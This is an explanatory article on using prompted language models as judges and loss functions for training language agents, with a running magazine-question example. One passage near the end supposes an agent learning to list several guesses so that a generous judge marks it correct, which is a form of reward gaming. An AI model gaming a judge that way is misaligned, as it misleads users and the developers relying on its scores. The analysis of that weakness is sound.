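# Prompted language models as loss functions for training language agents: templates, scores and labels

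## What is a prompted loss function?

A prompted loss function grades an AI system's work with a language model instead of an equation. The developer writes a fixed set of instructions that tell the language model to read the record of what the system did, comment on it and give it a score. A training procedure then uses this assessment to improve the system. The name comes from machine learning, where a loss function is the formula that measures how wrong a model's output is. Developers use prompted loss functions mostly to train language agents, because much of what these agents do has no formula for success.

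### Agents and their traces

A language agent carries out a task in several steps by calling a language model and tools. A tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the types of agent now in wide use: those that write software, do research, operate a computer through its screen, or talk with customers.

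Each run leaves a record of the inputs, prompts, tool calls, intermediate outputs and final output, which engineers call a trace or trajectory. The trace can differ from what happened in the world. In one of Anthropic's examples, a booking agent ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", but only the database can show whether a reservation exists. A grader that sees only the trace may have no evidence of the booking except that sentence.

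Consider a two-step agent that searches the web and then answers. A user asks it which women's lifestyle magazine Debbie Stoller and Marcelle Karp started in 1993. The correct answer is "BUST". One run might leave this trace:

| | Step 1: search | Step 2: answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's question | The question and the search results |
| Prompt | Write a search query for this question | Answer the question from the search results |
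| Tool call | Web search: "magazine Debbie Stoller Marcelle Karp 1993" | None |
| Output | A list of results, with an entry on BUST | The women's lifestyle magazine is "BUST" magazine. |

The agent found the right magazine but gave its name inside a sentence, so a user who wanted only the name would have to extract it. The expected answer and the wordy reply come from the grading instructions in *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents* by Zhou, Ou and colleagues (2024). The question and the two steps around them are illustrative.

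### The ordinary loss function

An ordinary loss function compares a model's output with the correct output and returns the distance between them as a number. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), this number is normally zero or more, smaller is better, and a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. The book's standard example is the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction and y is the true value. If the true value is 10, a prediction of 7 has a loss of 4.5 and a prediction of 9 has a loss of 0.5.

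The formula's derivative with respect to the prediction is ŷ − y. For the prediction of 7 this is −3, and the negative sign means that a higher prediction would lower the loss. To train a neural network, a program computes the loss's derivative with respect to each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

Formulas for text also exist, but they are crude. The simplest is exact match, which gives "BUST" a loss of 0 and every other reply a loss of 1, so the wordy reply gets the same loss as "Vogue". The F1 score is less strict and counts shared words. One of the wordy reply's seven words is in the reference answer, and the reference's single word is in the reply, so the score is the harmonic mean of 1/7 and 1, which is 0.25. "Vogue" scores 0. That ranking is sensible, but 0.25 is a low score for a reply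 that named the right magazine, and neither formula works without a reference answer.

### The prompted loss

Zhou and colleagues write their replacement as *L* = LLM(*P*(*τ*)), where *τ* is the trace, *P* is the evaluation template, and LLM is the judge, the language model that carries out the evaluation. The template is a prompt with slots that a program fills in for each run. The judge's whole output, including both comments and score, is the language loss. For the run above, it might be a 6 out of 10 and the advice to give only the magazine's name.

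Comments are the most obvious difference between a prompted loss function and an equation. A squared error of 4.5 shows only how large a mistake is, but a comment can identify what went wrong. In a survey of training with feedback in words, Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that looks up when the streamer IShowSpeed was born and answers "2005". The feedback is that the response must include the month and day, so whoever edits the agent's prompt has little left to work out.

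A higher score is also usually better, whereas a lower loss is better, so "loss" is a loose name for the score. Strictly, the loss for a score out of 10 would be 10 minus the score. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from the scores of its own attempts, can use the score directly as a reward.

Unlike an equation, a judge may return a different score for the same input, because language models normally pick each next word partly at random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score the same chatbot responses ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that its most consistent judge gave the same verdict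 on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. These judges were open-weight models, several of them from 2024, and they graded chatbot replies, so the exact figures may not carry over to a current judge reading an agent's trace. A developer can largely remove the variation by making the judge always choose its most likely next word, but the resulting score can still be wrong.

Finally, a prompted loss has no usable derivative. The developer often wants to change the wording of a prompt, and no small numerical step leads from "Answer the question" to "Give only the name". Many judges also run on a company's servers, where outside developers cannot differentiate through them. Text editing therefore uses a language gradient instead, which is written advice, derived from the language loss, on how to change one part of the agent. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, presented the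 word "gradient" as a metaphor. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the metaphor and concluded that it does not accurately explain how such methods behave, although the methods often improve prompts. Reinforcement learning does not need the derivative of the loss. It treats the score as a plain number and differentiates only the probability that the model assigns to its own outputs, so that it can make high-scoring outputs more likely.

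### Why use one?

Because a prompted loss has so many drawbacks, its use has to be justified by tasks that have no equation for the loss. For example, one task in Zhou and colleagues' experiments is to take four random sentences and write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of the sentences. A few lines of code can check the endings, but nobody has a formula for coherence.

They also name software development as a field where no equation defines success, but the claim is too strong for that field. Anthropic calls automatic tests the natural grader for coding agents, since running the code shows whether it works. Tests don't measure whether the code is readable or well designed, so a prompted judge grades those qualities alongside them.

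Other tasks have many right results. Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, work with agents that combine outside services to fulfil a request, and note that several different runs may satisfy the same user. Comparing each run with one reference answer would penalise most of the good ones. People can also recognise some goals without being able to define them. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, mention a user who wants a "versatile" negotiator. It is hard to write a reward function for versatility but easy to describe it or give an example.

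Human graders could handle all of this, and Anthropic treats expert human judgment as the standard for calibrating a model's grades. But people are slow and expensive, and training may require a grade for each of thousands of runs.

### Two uses in training

Text editing changes an agent's prompts, tools or notes and leaves the model's weights as they are. In the magazine example, the judge's advice to reply with the name only would become a new line in the prompt of step 2. The advantages Lin and colleagues list include that a person can read the change and that the method works with closed models, whose weights the developer cannot change. In *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent read past traces with their results and rewrote the tools that another agent used. A tool that reported a phone line's data usage and limit could, for example, be made to return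 the remaining data as well. Completion rose by 7.25 percentage points on the telecom tasks of a customer-service benchmark. The pass or fail results came from the benchmark's own evaluators, not from a prompted judge, but a prompted loss could also provide the verdict that text editing needs on each run.

Weight training changes the numbers inside the model, here by reinforcement learning on the judge's score. *ARCO* (2026), a paper on rewards for multi-step agents, describes reinforcement learning as a standard approach to improving them. The magazine agent would attempt the question several times, the judge would score each attempt, and training would make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The judge's comments are typically not used in the update. Gupta and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model in this way. A stronger model, GPT-5, wrote a single rubric for each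 of about 300 tasks, listing weighted criteria such as whether the agent chose suitable tools and whether its answer rested on what the tools returned. A judge then scored every run from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted combination of those scores.

### Judging with and without the answer

In supervised judging, the template includes the ground truth, or label, which is information from outside the judge about the right result, such as a reference answer or a test outcome. In unsupervised judging, the judge has only the task description and the trace.

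A supervised judge of the magazine agent is given the correct answer, "BUST", and only has to compare the agent's reply with it. An unsupervised judge can check whether the reply fits the question and agrees with the search results. If the search returned the wrong magazine, the judge has to detect the error from its own knowledge or from some oddity in the trace.

A judge gives a false positive when it passes a failed run, and a false negative when it fails a successful one. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats false positives as much worse, because they let broken agents through and steer optimization towards bad behaviour, while a false negative only leads to a retry or a discarded sample. This reasoning is persuasive for deciding whether to release an agent. In training, however, false negatives are more harmful than it suggests,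 because a judge that repeatedly fails good runs teaches the agent to avoid them.

### Origins

The idea developed in 2023 and 2024 from separate lines of work. Early in 2023, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description of a task, a user's goal and an account of what a learning agent had just done, and asked whether this met the goal. They converted the answer to a 0 or a 1 and used it as the agent's reward. The agents played simple bargaining and negotiation games and were not language agents in the sense used here, but their reward came from a prompted language model.

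In June 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* made language models accepted as graders of chatbots. Strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The models were tested on which of two chatbot answers people preferred, which is much easier to judge from text than whether an agent completed a long task.

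*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had used written criticism for training a month earlier. It showed a language model a prompt and examples that the prompt had got wrong, asked it to describe the prompt's flaws, and called the description a "gradient". A further call rewrote the prompt to fix those flaws. The procedure then chose among the rewritten prompts by their F1 score on examples with human labels, rather than by a score from a model.

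Two papers from June 2024 combined the words and the number and described a loss in language. Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the objective be a sentence that a prompted model evaluates, and applied this to tasks ranging from code to radiotherapy plans. Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to language agents. Their loss takes the trace of all the agent's steps as input, and the agent's prompts, tools and order of steps can be changed in response. Both groups used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so their scores are now of historical interest.

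## How does the loss drive an agent's training?

A judge's verdict improves an agent only if some procedure turns it into an edit. Zhou and colleagues modelled their procedure, agent symbolic learning, on the way neural networks learn. A network's training program works backwards from the last layer, using calculus to find how each weight affected the loss. In agent symbolic learning, the agent's steps, called nodes, take the place of the layers, each node's prompts and tools take the place of the weights, and calls to a language model take the place of the calculus.

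### From the run to the language gradients

Training starts with the forward pass, an ordinary run of the agent. The judge then reads the whole trace and returns the language loss *L*.

The backward pass begins at the last node and ends at the first. At each node, a language model writes a language gradient according to the formula

∇ₙ = LLM(*G*(∇ₙ₊₁, *I*ₙ, *O*ₙ, *P*ₙ, *T*ₙ, *L*))

where *G* is a prompt template for writing gradients, ∇ₙ₊₁ is the gradient of the node that ran next, *I*ₙ and *O*ₙ are the current node's input and output, and *P*ₙ and *T*ₙ are its prompts and tools. The last node has no successor, so its ∇ₙ₊₁ is empty.

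The formula includes the next node's gradient because a step can follow its own prompt and still pass on something useless. Suppose a user asks the magazine agent when *BUST* first appeared, and the search query leaves out the date. The answer step will fail because of a fault in the search step. Each gradient call produces advice on the current node's prompt and a requirement for the previous node's output, such as "the results must include the launch date". The requirement goes into the next call, so criticism of the final answer can reach the step that caused the problem. The language model identifies that step by reading the trace, but no experiment checks whether it picked the right one.

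The gradient template also includes a warning that the agent will use the same prompt on many different inputs, so the advice has to be general. Otherwise the easiest way to correct the magazine agent would be to write "BUST" into its prompt.

In the formula, every node receives the whole language loss, including the score. But the templates that Zhou and colleagues printed have slots for suggestions and requirements and none for the score, so the score isn't used to write the advice.

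### The edits

Three optimisers, each a prompt or a chain of prompts for a language model, turn the gradients into changes to the agent. The prompt optimiser divides a node's prompt into four components (task description, few-shot examples, principles and output format) and has separate instructions for rewriting each. The tool optimiser first selects whether to improve, delete or create a tool, then calls a prompt for that operation. The pipeline optimiser can add, delete or move nodes. For example, it could give the magazine agent a third step that checks the answer against the search results.

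Some edits are illegal because the result has to work as code. A rewritten prompt must keep the slots that the program fills in, and a change to the pipeline must be in a format the program can read. The system retries an illegal edit up to three times and discards it if the error persists. Each optimiser's prompt also contains a "learning rate", which is an instruction on how aggressively the model should edit. In a neural network, the learning rate is a number that sets the size of each adjustment.

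An edit based on one run may suit only that run. Zhou and colleagues therefore also describe a batched version, in which the agent attempts several examples and each attempt gets its own loss and gradients. The optimiser receives all the gradients for a node together and writes one edit based on all of them. If one gradient contains a request for a bare name and another contains a request for a full date, the optimiser can write an instruction that covers both.

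### The rollback

After an edit, the system reruns the current example and has the judge score the new run. If the score has dropped, the system restores the old agent. Otherwise it keeps the edit, even if the score is unchanged.

The table below shows one full update of the magazine agent when the evaluation template includes the correct answer. The first reply, the judge's criticism of it, and the rule that an exact match earns a 10 come from Zhou and colleagues' instructions. The other details are illustrative.

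| Stage | Part of the loss used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | None | The agent replies: The women's lifestyle magazine is "BUST" magazine. |
| Loss | The judge writes both parts | Comment: be more concise. Score: 6 out of 10 |
| Gradient for step 2 (answer) | Comments | Advice: the prompt should ask for the answer alone. Requirement for step 1: the results must name the magazine |
| Gradient for step 1 (search) | Comments, through the requirement | The results already name *BUST*, so the prompt needs no change |
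| Edit | Comments | Step 2's prompt becomes "Answer the question from the search results. Give only the name." |
| Second run | None | The agent replies: BUST |
| Rollback check | Score | The score has risen to 10, so the edit stays |

The comments determine what changes. The score is used only to decide whether to keep the change, so a rise from 6 to 7 would have had the same effect as the rise to 10.

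This rollback is a weak safeguard. The system re-runs only the question that prompted the edit, so it can miss that "Give only the name" is a bad instruction for a question about a date. The same judge also gives the advice and scores the result. If an unsupervised judge wrongly identifies the magazine that the two founders started, it can advise the agent to name that magazine and then give the answer a good score. Random variation in the score can also cause the system to undo a good edit or keep a bad one.

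The procedure also takes many model calls. Even without any work on tools, the update above needs about eleven: two for the run, one for the loss, two for the gradients, three to consider edits to the prompts and the pipeline, two for the second run and one for the second score.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three standard benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; MATH, a set of competition problems; and HumanEval, which asks for short programs. They turned tools off for all three. They mainly compared the method with DSPy, a framework that uses a numerical metric to search for the best combination of prompt components.

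| Benchmark | Model | Agent before training | After symbolic learning | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (exact match, %) | GPT-3.5 | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| HotPotQA (exact match, %) | GPT-4 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| MATH (accuracy, %) | GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 38.8 | 17.3 |
| MATH (accuracy, %) | GPT-4 | 56.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (solved at first attempt, %) | GPT-3.5 | 59.5 | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| HumanEval (solved at first attempt, %) | GPT-4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 77.3 |

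The paper says that the method consistently outperforms all the others, but DSPy beat it on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 and tied with it on one measure of HotPotQA. The weaker model, GPT-3.5, gained more than GPT-4 on every benchmark. On MATH, GPT-3.5 gained 15 points and GPT-4 gained less than 5.

The method did better on the open-ended tasks. In creative writing, the agent's grade rose from 4.2 to 6.9 with GPT-3.5 and from 6.0 to 7.4 with GPT-4. The optimiser produced a pipeline that plans, writes and then revises, which a human developer might also have designed. However, GPT-4 did the grading. Because the method edits the agent using a language model's judgements, it may raise the grades a language model gives even if human readers would notice less improvement.

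The software tasks had a firmer measure. The agent had to build five simple games, such as Snake and 2048, from a short description. A program that failed to run scored 1, and one that worked flawlessly scored 4. The average rose from 2.4 to 3.8, and four of the five games reached the top score. The gain is large, but five games are too few to show how well the method would work on other software.

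The paper does not isolate the contribution of the loss. It has no ablation, which would remove one component to measure its effect, and it does not compare training with and without labels. The closest comparison is a baseline in which a language model rewrote each node's prompt without language gradients. With GPT-3.5, this baseline scored 22.5 on MATH, compared with 38.8 for the full method, and 63.5 on HumanEval, one point below the full method. Something in the full method greatly improved the MATH score, but the experiment cannot show whether it was the judge's comments, the backward pass, the rollback or the freedom to change the pipeline.

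### TextGrad: the loss as an instruction

Yuksekgonul and colleagues published a more general design in the same month. In TextGrad, a developer describes a system as a graph of variables, most of them pieces of text, and marks the ones to improve. The simplest graph has two calls:

Prediction = LLM(Prompt + Question)

Evaluation = LLM(Evaluation instruction + Prediction)

The evaluation instruction is the loss function. For the magazine agent, it might be "Check that the answer is correct and contains nothing but the name." The judge's reply is ordinary text and need not include a score. A language model then reads the reply and explains how to improve the prediction. In another call, a language model uses that explanation, the prompt and the prediction to explain how to improve the prompt. In the final call, a language model rewrites the prompt.

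In this simple graph, the judge reads only the prediction, whereas Zhou and colleagues' judge reads the whole trace. TextGrad uses the intermediate text on the way back through the graph. If several later steps use the same variable, that variable receives criticism from each of them. A graph with *n* connections needs at most *n* extra calls to write the gradients. To train on a batch, the program joins the criticisms from all the examples. TextGrad changes the contents of the variables but not the order of the steps, which the developer sets.

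The loss can work with or without a label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and revise its own answers to difficult science questions without showing it the correct answers. Accuracy on the GPQA benchmark rose from 51% to 55% after three revisions and a majority vote among all the versions. Some of this gain may have come from the vote, because the baseline didn't use one.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues used labels to improve prompts. GPT-4o wrote feedback on the work of the weaker GPT-3.5, and the program adopted a new prompt only if it did better on a separate validation set. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' rollback, this check requires a new prompt to work on questions that were not used to write it. After 12 rounds with three examples each, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, the same as DSPy's. On an object-counting task, it rose from 77.8%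 to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy. The journal version appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

### GEPA: written feedback and a metric

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) takes the score and the text feedback from separate sources. Its optimiser requires an ordinary metric, such as exact match or the share of tests passed, and a feedback function that returns the metric's score together with text. The text can come from the evaluation itself, such as a compiler's error message for a failure that the metric reduces to a 0. It can also be a list of unmet criteria or a human grader's explanation.

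In each round, GEPA runs the agent on a small batch of training examples and selects one of its modules, or steps, in rotation. A language model reads the module's prompt, the trace, the score and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. The agent then attempts the same batch again. If its average score rises, GEPA evaluates the new version on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. Otherwise, it discards the new prompt.

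The new prompts can be much more informative than the old ones. In a system that searches twice before it answers, one original prompt was only an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version specified that the second search should look for what the first had missed, with the example of looking up the population of the Madeira archipelago when the first search had found only that of a small parish.

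The pool lets GEPA make fuller use of the scores by comparing prompts on each question. Suppose that prompt A gets the first two of three validation questions right and prompt B gets only the third. An optimiser that always continued from the prompt with the best average would drop B. GEPA keeps every candidate that is the best on at least one question, unless another candidate is at least as good on every question and better on at least one. It then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which that candidate leads. In this example, it would continue from A two thirds of the time and from B one third of the time, and might learn from B how to handle the third question.

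Agrawal and colleagues tested how much this selection rule matters by keeping the rest of the optimiser fixed. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, gained an average of 12.4 points across four tasks under GEPA's rule, but only 6.1 points when the optimiser always continued from the best candidate, as TextGrad does. Good written feedback therefore explains only part of GEPA's gain, and the use of the scores accounts for about half of it in this experiment. With GPT-4.1 mini and six tasks, the average rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GEPA and to 59.1 with TextGrad.

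The scores also require the most runs. GEPA reached its best results with 79 to 737 training runs per task, but its total budgets ranged from about 1,800 to 7,100 runs, most of them for validation.

The same study compared GEPA with weight training. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA reached an average score of 54.9 after about 3,900 runs per task, whereas a reinforcement learning method (GRPO) reached 48.9 after 24,000. GRPO scored higher on only one of the six tasks, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32. This result counts against the view of Lin and colleagues, who argue in their survey that reinforcement learning on verifiable results is a much better choice for the problems on which researchers currently test text editing. The experiment used one small model and a fixed budget, so it doesn't refute them, but it shows that text editing can get more out of a few thousand runs.

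### How developers build these optimisers in 2026

Developers still run the agent, evaluate the run, have a language model propose an edit, and keep the edit if it helps. They have changed almost everything about how these steps are done.

The parts of an agent that the optimiser may edit have changed. Much of the 2026 work concerns the harness, which *VERSE* (2026) defines as the prompts, tools, memory and control flow that turn a language model into an acting system. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tunes all these parts together so that the optimiser can account for trade-offs between them. Zhou and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that improving each node separately could leave the whole agent stuck at a mediocre level. *AT-AT* uses a narrower design, in which a coding agent edits only the tools. It works from traces that already have results, without new runs during optimisation.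 This saves money, but no new run can expose a bad edit before the optimiser finishes.

Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the value of feedback beyond a score, which Zhou and colleagues did not. Their *optimize_anything* extends GEPA from prompts to any text, including program code and whole agents. The developer supplies an evaluator that returns a score and "side information", such as an error message, a written critique or an image. They call this the counterpart of the gradient, because it can show why a candidate failed and how to fix it. In experiments on prompts, a geometric packing problem and code for graphics processors, the optimiser converged four to six times faster with side information than with scores alone, and its final results were substantially better.

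The form of the feedback matters, however. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, let a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, rewrite the program around another model. The coding agent can search through the code, scores and full traces of every earlier version. On a text classification task, they compared this full access with two restricted versions:

| Information available to the coding agent | Median accuracy of the programs it wrote | Best accuracy |
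|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The summaries added almost nothing. This counts against a method that passes on only a judge's comments, because such comments also compress the trace. The two studies don't contradict each other, since an error message is direct evidence of what went wrong, while a summary may omit the detail that matters. But the summaries were tested on only one task and were not a judge's advice on how to fix a particular step, so this is not a direct test of language gradients.

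Full traces can be very long. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation in their largest setting generates up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with about 15,000 for TextGrad and 8,000 for GEPA. No model could read that much in one prompt, so the coding agent opens files selectively, with a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding setting. Lee and colleagues think the approach became practical only when coding agents improved around early 2026. *AutoSaddler* (2026) also argues that long traces often require deeper diagnosis than simple reflection.

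Some newer methods test which step failed instead of guessing. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) takes each failed run of a multi-agent system and adds a hint to one agent's prompt at a time, starting with the last agent. The hint draws on the correct answer or on rules that the output must satisfy. If the system then succeeds, the optimiser edits that agent's prompt. A language model compares the agent's outputs with and without the hint and describes how to change the prompt so that the agent would produce the better output unaided. In the magazine example, a hint to the answer step would yield "BUST", and comparing this with the original sentence would show what to change.

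Hints of this kind fixed 186 of 244 failures across five benchmarks. The test finds an agent whose correction is enough to repair the run, which is not always the agent that caused the failure. If the search step had found the wrong magazine, a hint that revealed the answer could still let the last agent reply correctly, and the optimiser would then edit the wrong prompt.

Chu and colleagues also changed the batching. TextGrad joins the criticisms of randomly chosen examples, which may concern unrelated mistakes. Chu and colleagues' optimiser groups criticisms that share a remedy and writes one general piece of advice for each group. With GPT-5-mini, it improved on the untrained system by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 9.2 for GEPA and 6.3 for TextGrad. It cost an average of $27 per benchmark, compared with $35 for GEPA and $97 for TextGrad. On two of the five benchmarks, TextGrad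 scored the same as the untrained system, which suggests that none of its edits passed validation.

Their figures also show that a rollback on the original examples guarantees little. On two of the benchmarks, 72% of the new optimiser's edits raised the score on the failures they were based on, but only 27% of those successful edits also raised the score on the validation set. For GEPA and TextGrad, the validation rates were 14% and 21%, not necessarily in that order. Zhou and colleagues' rollback makes only the first check, so it would probably have kept many edits that did not help with other inputs.

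*GBC* (2026) uses actual derivatives to trace failures. It computes how strongly each agent's output depends on the text the agent received, and links these dependencies into a graph. It then attaches a loss written in words to the final output and follows the graph backwards. A language model still writes the new prompts, but the derivatives help determine which earlier text it should look at.

Validation on separate examples has become common. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) compares each new version with the best earlier one on a validation set and keeps the better. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) supports such comparisons with saved versions of the agent, a fixed evaluation budget and structured traces. Most of these systems accept or reject an edit using a score based on a reference answer, a test or another task metric.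 A prompted judge can supply the score where no such metric exists, but the published gains come mostly from settings with a task metric.

Finally, some methods also train the optimiser. Ye and colleagues use one agent to revise the procedure by which a second agent edits prompts, files and code. Across five fields, including finance and law, this beat the best earlier methods by a relative 16.9% on average. *Harness-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the weights of a model that writes text edits, rewarding each edit by how much it helps an agent whose own weights stay fixed. In *VERSE*, the optimiser rewrites its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds, but a preliminary study found that this helped only when the optimiser could check its work by running it.

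## What goes into the evaluation template?

A judge can grade only what the developer includes in the template, so the template determines whether the judge's advice to the magazine agent concerns the wording of the answer, the search that produced it or something the user never cared about. Zhou and colleagues divide the template into six components. A program fills in the task description, the input and the trace for each run. The few-shot examples, the principles and the output format stay the same for every task and training example.

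### The six components

The table gives illustrative contents for the magazine agent and the fault that each omission would probably cause.

| Component | Content for the magazine agent | Likely fault without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Answer factual questions from a web search and give only the answer | The judge has to guess whether the user wants a bare name or a sentence |
| Input | The question about Stoller and Karp | The judge cannot tell which question "BUST" answers |
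| Trace | The search query, the results and the reply | The judge cannot check the reply against the results or find the step that failed |
| Few-shot examples | Sample runs, each with a comment and a score | The judge has to work out from the rules alone how strict to be |
| Principles | Deduct points for surplus words | The judge applies its own idea of a good answer |
| Output format | A comment, then a score on a separate line | The program cannot find the score |

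The task description covers how the agent should handle any question, while the input is the specific question it received. This background helps a judge even when the question looks complete. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, used GLM-4-Plus to grade answers about a paper and found that the paper's title and abstract helped the model understand the context of the questions. The trace is harder to supply because a developer may have to shorten a long one and risk cutting the evidence.

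The output format matters because training can't use a score that a program fails to find. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe a memory system for agents and print the template of the judge that tested it. They warn the judge not to write both CORRECT and WRONG in its reply, because this "will break the evaluation script". But their format is ambiguous. In one line they request a sentence of reasoning followed by the verdict, and in the last line they request only the verdict, in JSON format, so a judge that follows the last line gives no reasons.

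The order of the output can matter too. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a comment can influence the score only if it comes first. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o grade chatbot responses from 1 to 5, with and without written feedback before the score, and measured the correlation between its scores and human scores. Feedback raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when the template contained neither grading criteria nor a reference answer, but made almost no difference when it contained both (0.664 without feedback and 0.666 with it). Text editing needs the comments anyway, so putting them first requires no extra output. Many current models reason before they reply, which probably makes the order less important than it was for GPT-4o.

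### The two printed templates

Zhou and colleagues print two versions of their loss in an appendix. In one, called the scoring template here, the judge produces a score and suggestions. In the other, the advice-only template, the judge receives a score from elsewhere and produces only suggestions.

The scoring template opens with a role. The judge is "a fine-tuner of a large model" and will receive the model's output and the expected correct result. It must give a score out of 10 and suggestions for changing the output, each inside its own pair of tags so that a program can find them. Two slots follow, one for the output and one for the expected result. Three notes complete the template:

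1. The judge must use the tags.
2. The output should be as close to the expected result as possible while being correct. The example is the wordy "BUST" reply, which should draw advice to be more concise.
3. A score of 10 requires an output identical to the expected result, apart from capital letters, with nothing superfluous. Surplus content costs points even if the meaning is right.

The notes define only the score of 10. They don't specify how many points the wordy reply should lose, so the 6 in the earlier example could as easily have been an 8. They also don't specify that a wrong magazine must score lower than the right one given in a long sentence, although any sensible judge would assume so. A 10 means an exact match, which a line of code can check more reliably than a model and with less compute. The judge is useful for scoring replies that aren't exact matches, and for the suggestions.

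The template requires suggestions even when the output is perfect. This could lead to needless edits, although the prompt optimiser may leave the prompt unchanged. The suggestions are about the output, not the agent's prompt, and the backward pass then turns a suggestion such as "Be more concise" into advice on the prompt.

The advice-only template has the same two slots, plus one for the score and one for an explanation of how the score works. The judge's stated goal is to optimise the score, but it can reply with a set sentence if the output is already satisfactory. The template keeps the "BUST" rule but drops the definition of a 10 because the judge no longer assigns the score. This template suits tasks with an ordinary metric. For example, a judge that receives the wordy reply's low F1 score can work out that removing words will raise it. GEPA later used a similar division between scoring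 and advice.

Neither template matches the description of the six components very well.

| Component | Scoring template | Advice-only template |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | No slot | No slot |
| Input | No slot | No slot |
| Trace | The output only | The output only |
| Few-shot examples | One, inside a rule | One, inside a rule |
| Principles | Match the expected result and avoid surplus words | The same, and raise the given score |
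| Output format | Tags for score and suggestions | Tags for suggestions |
| Correct answer (optional in the description) | Required | Required |

The templates, as printed, don't include the user's question or the search results. If the judge has the correct answer, it can still compare two short strings, the output and the expected result. A program could paste the whole trace into the output slot, but then the rule that the output must equal the expected result would make no sense. The backward pass therefore has to find the faulty step.

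The larger gap is that the appendix contains no template for training without labels, which Zhou and colleagues present as the way for agents to improve themselves after release. Both printed templates require an expected result, so neither fits the paper's creative-writing task, which has no single expected passage.

The template in the released software seems to have four possible openings, depending on whether it includes the correct answer and whether it includes a score. They appear in a developer's blog post in Chinese, *agent 自反馈实现用户triage feedback 自动化分析*, which prints a configuration the developer had adapted to sort support tickets. The configuration has a slot for the task description but none for the trace. In the version with neither answer nor score, the judge reads the task description and the output and gives a score out of 10.

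Both sets of closing notes in the configuration require a comparison with the "expected result". If the program attaches either set to the label-free opening, the prompt will require an exact match for a score of 10 without including the result to match. The judge might ignore the rule, or guess an answer and grade the agent against it. The notes also still contain the "BUST" example, which has nothing to do with sorting tickets. The developer reworded parts of the configuration, so the original may differ, but these notes are almost identical to the ones in the appendix.

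### Strict and generous principles

Chhikara and colleagues used a judge with a rule opposite to the "BUST" rule. The judge receives a question, the correct ("gold") answer and the agent's answer, which it labels CORRECT or WRONG. The questions test whether an agent remembers facts from long conversations, such as what somebody bought in Hawaii. The template instructs the judge to be generous and to accept a much longer answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". A date in a different format also counts as correct if it is the same date.

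Here is how four replies from the magazine agent would fare if a judge applied each rule as written:

| Reply | Strict rule: match the expected result, with no surplus words | Generous rule: touch on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| BUST | 10 | CORRECT |
| The women's lifestyle magazine is "BUST" magazine. | Below 10, with advice to be more concise | CORRECT |
| It was Ms., Sassy or BUST. | Below 10 | CORRECT on a literal reading |
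| Vogue | Low, though the template sets no figure | Unclear, since it is the wrong magazine on the same topic |

Under the strict rule, text editing would add "Give only the name" to the agent's prompt. The judge would accept the sentence under the generous rule, so the prompt would stay as it is. In weight training, the generous rule would give the bare name and the sentence the same reward, so training would not favor either. The reply with three magazines is more worrying, because an agent rewarded under a literal reading of the generous rule could learn to list several guesses to raise the chance that one of them is right.

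This criticism doesn't apply to the rule's original use, because Chhikara and colleagues measured finished systems, which could not adapt to the judge. They also had good reason to avoid counting shared words, because "Alice is born in July" shares most of its words with the correct "Alice was born in March". The strict rule isn't always better, since the principle has to reflect who will use the output. A program that stores the name in a database needs "BUST" alone, while a person in conversation may prefer the sentence.

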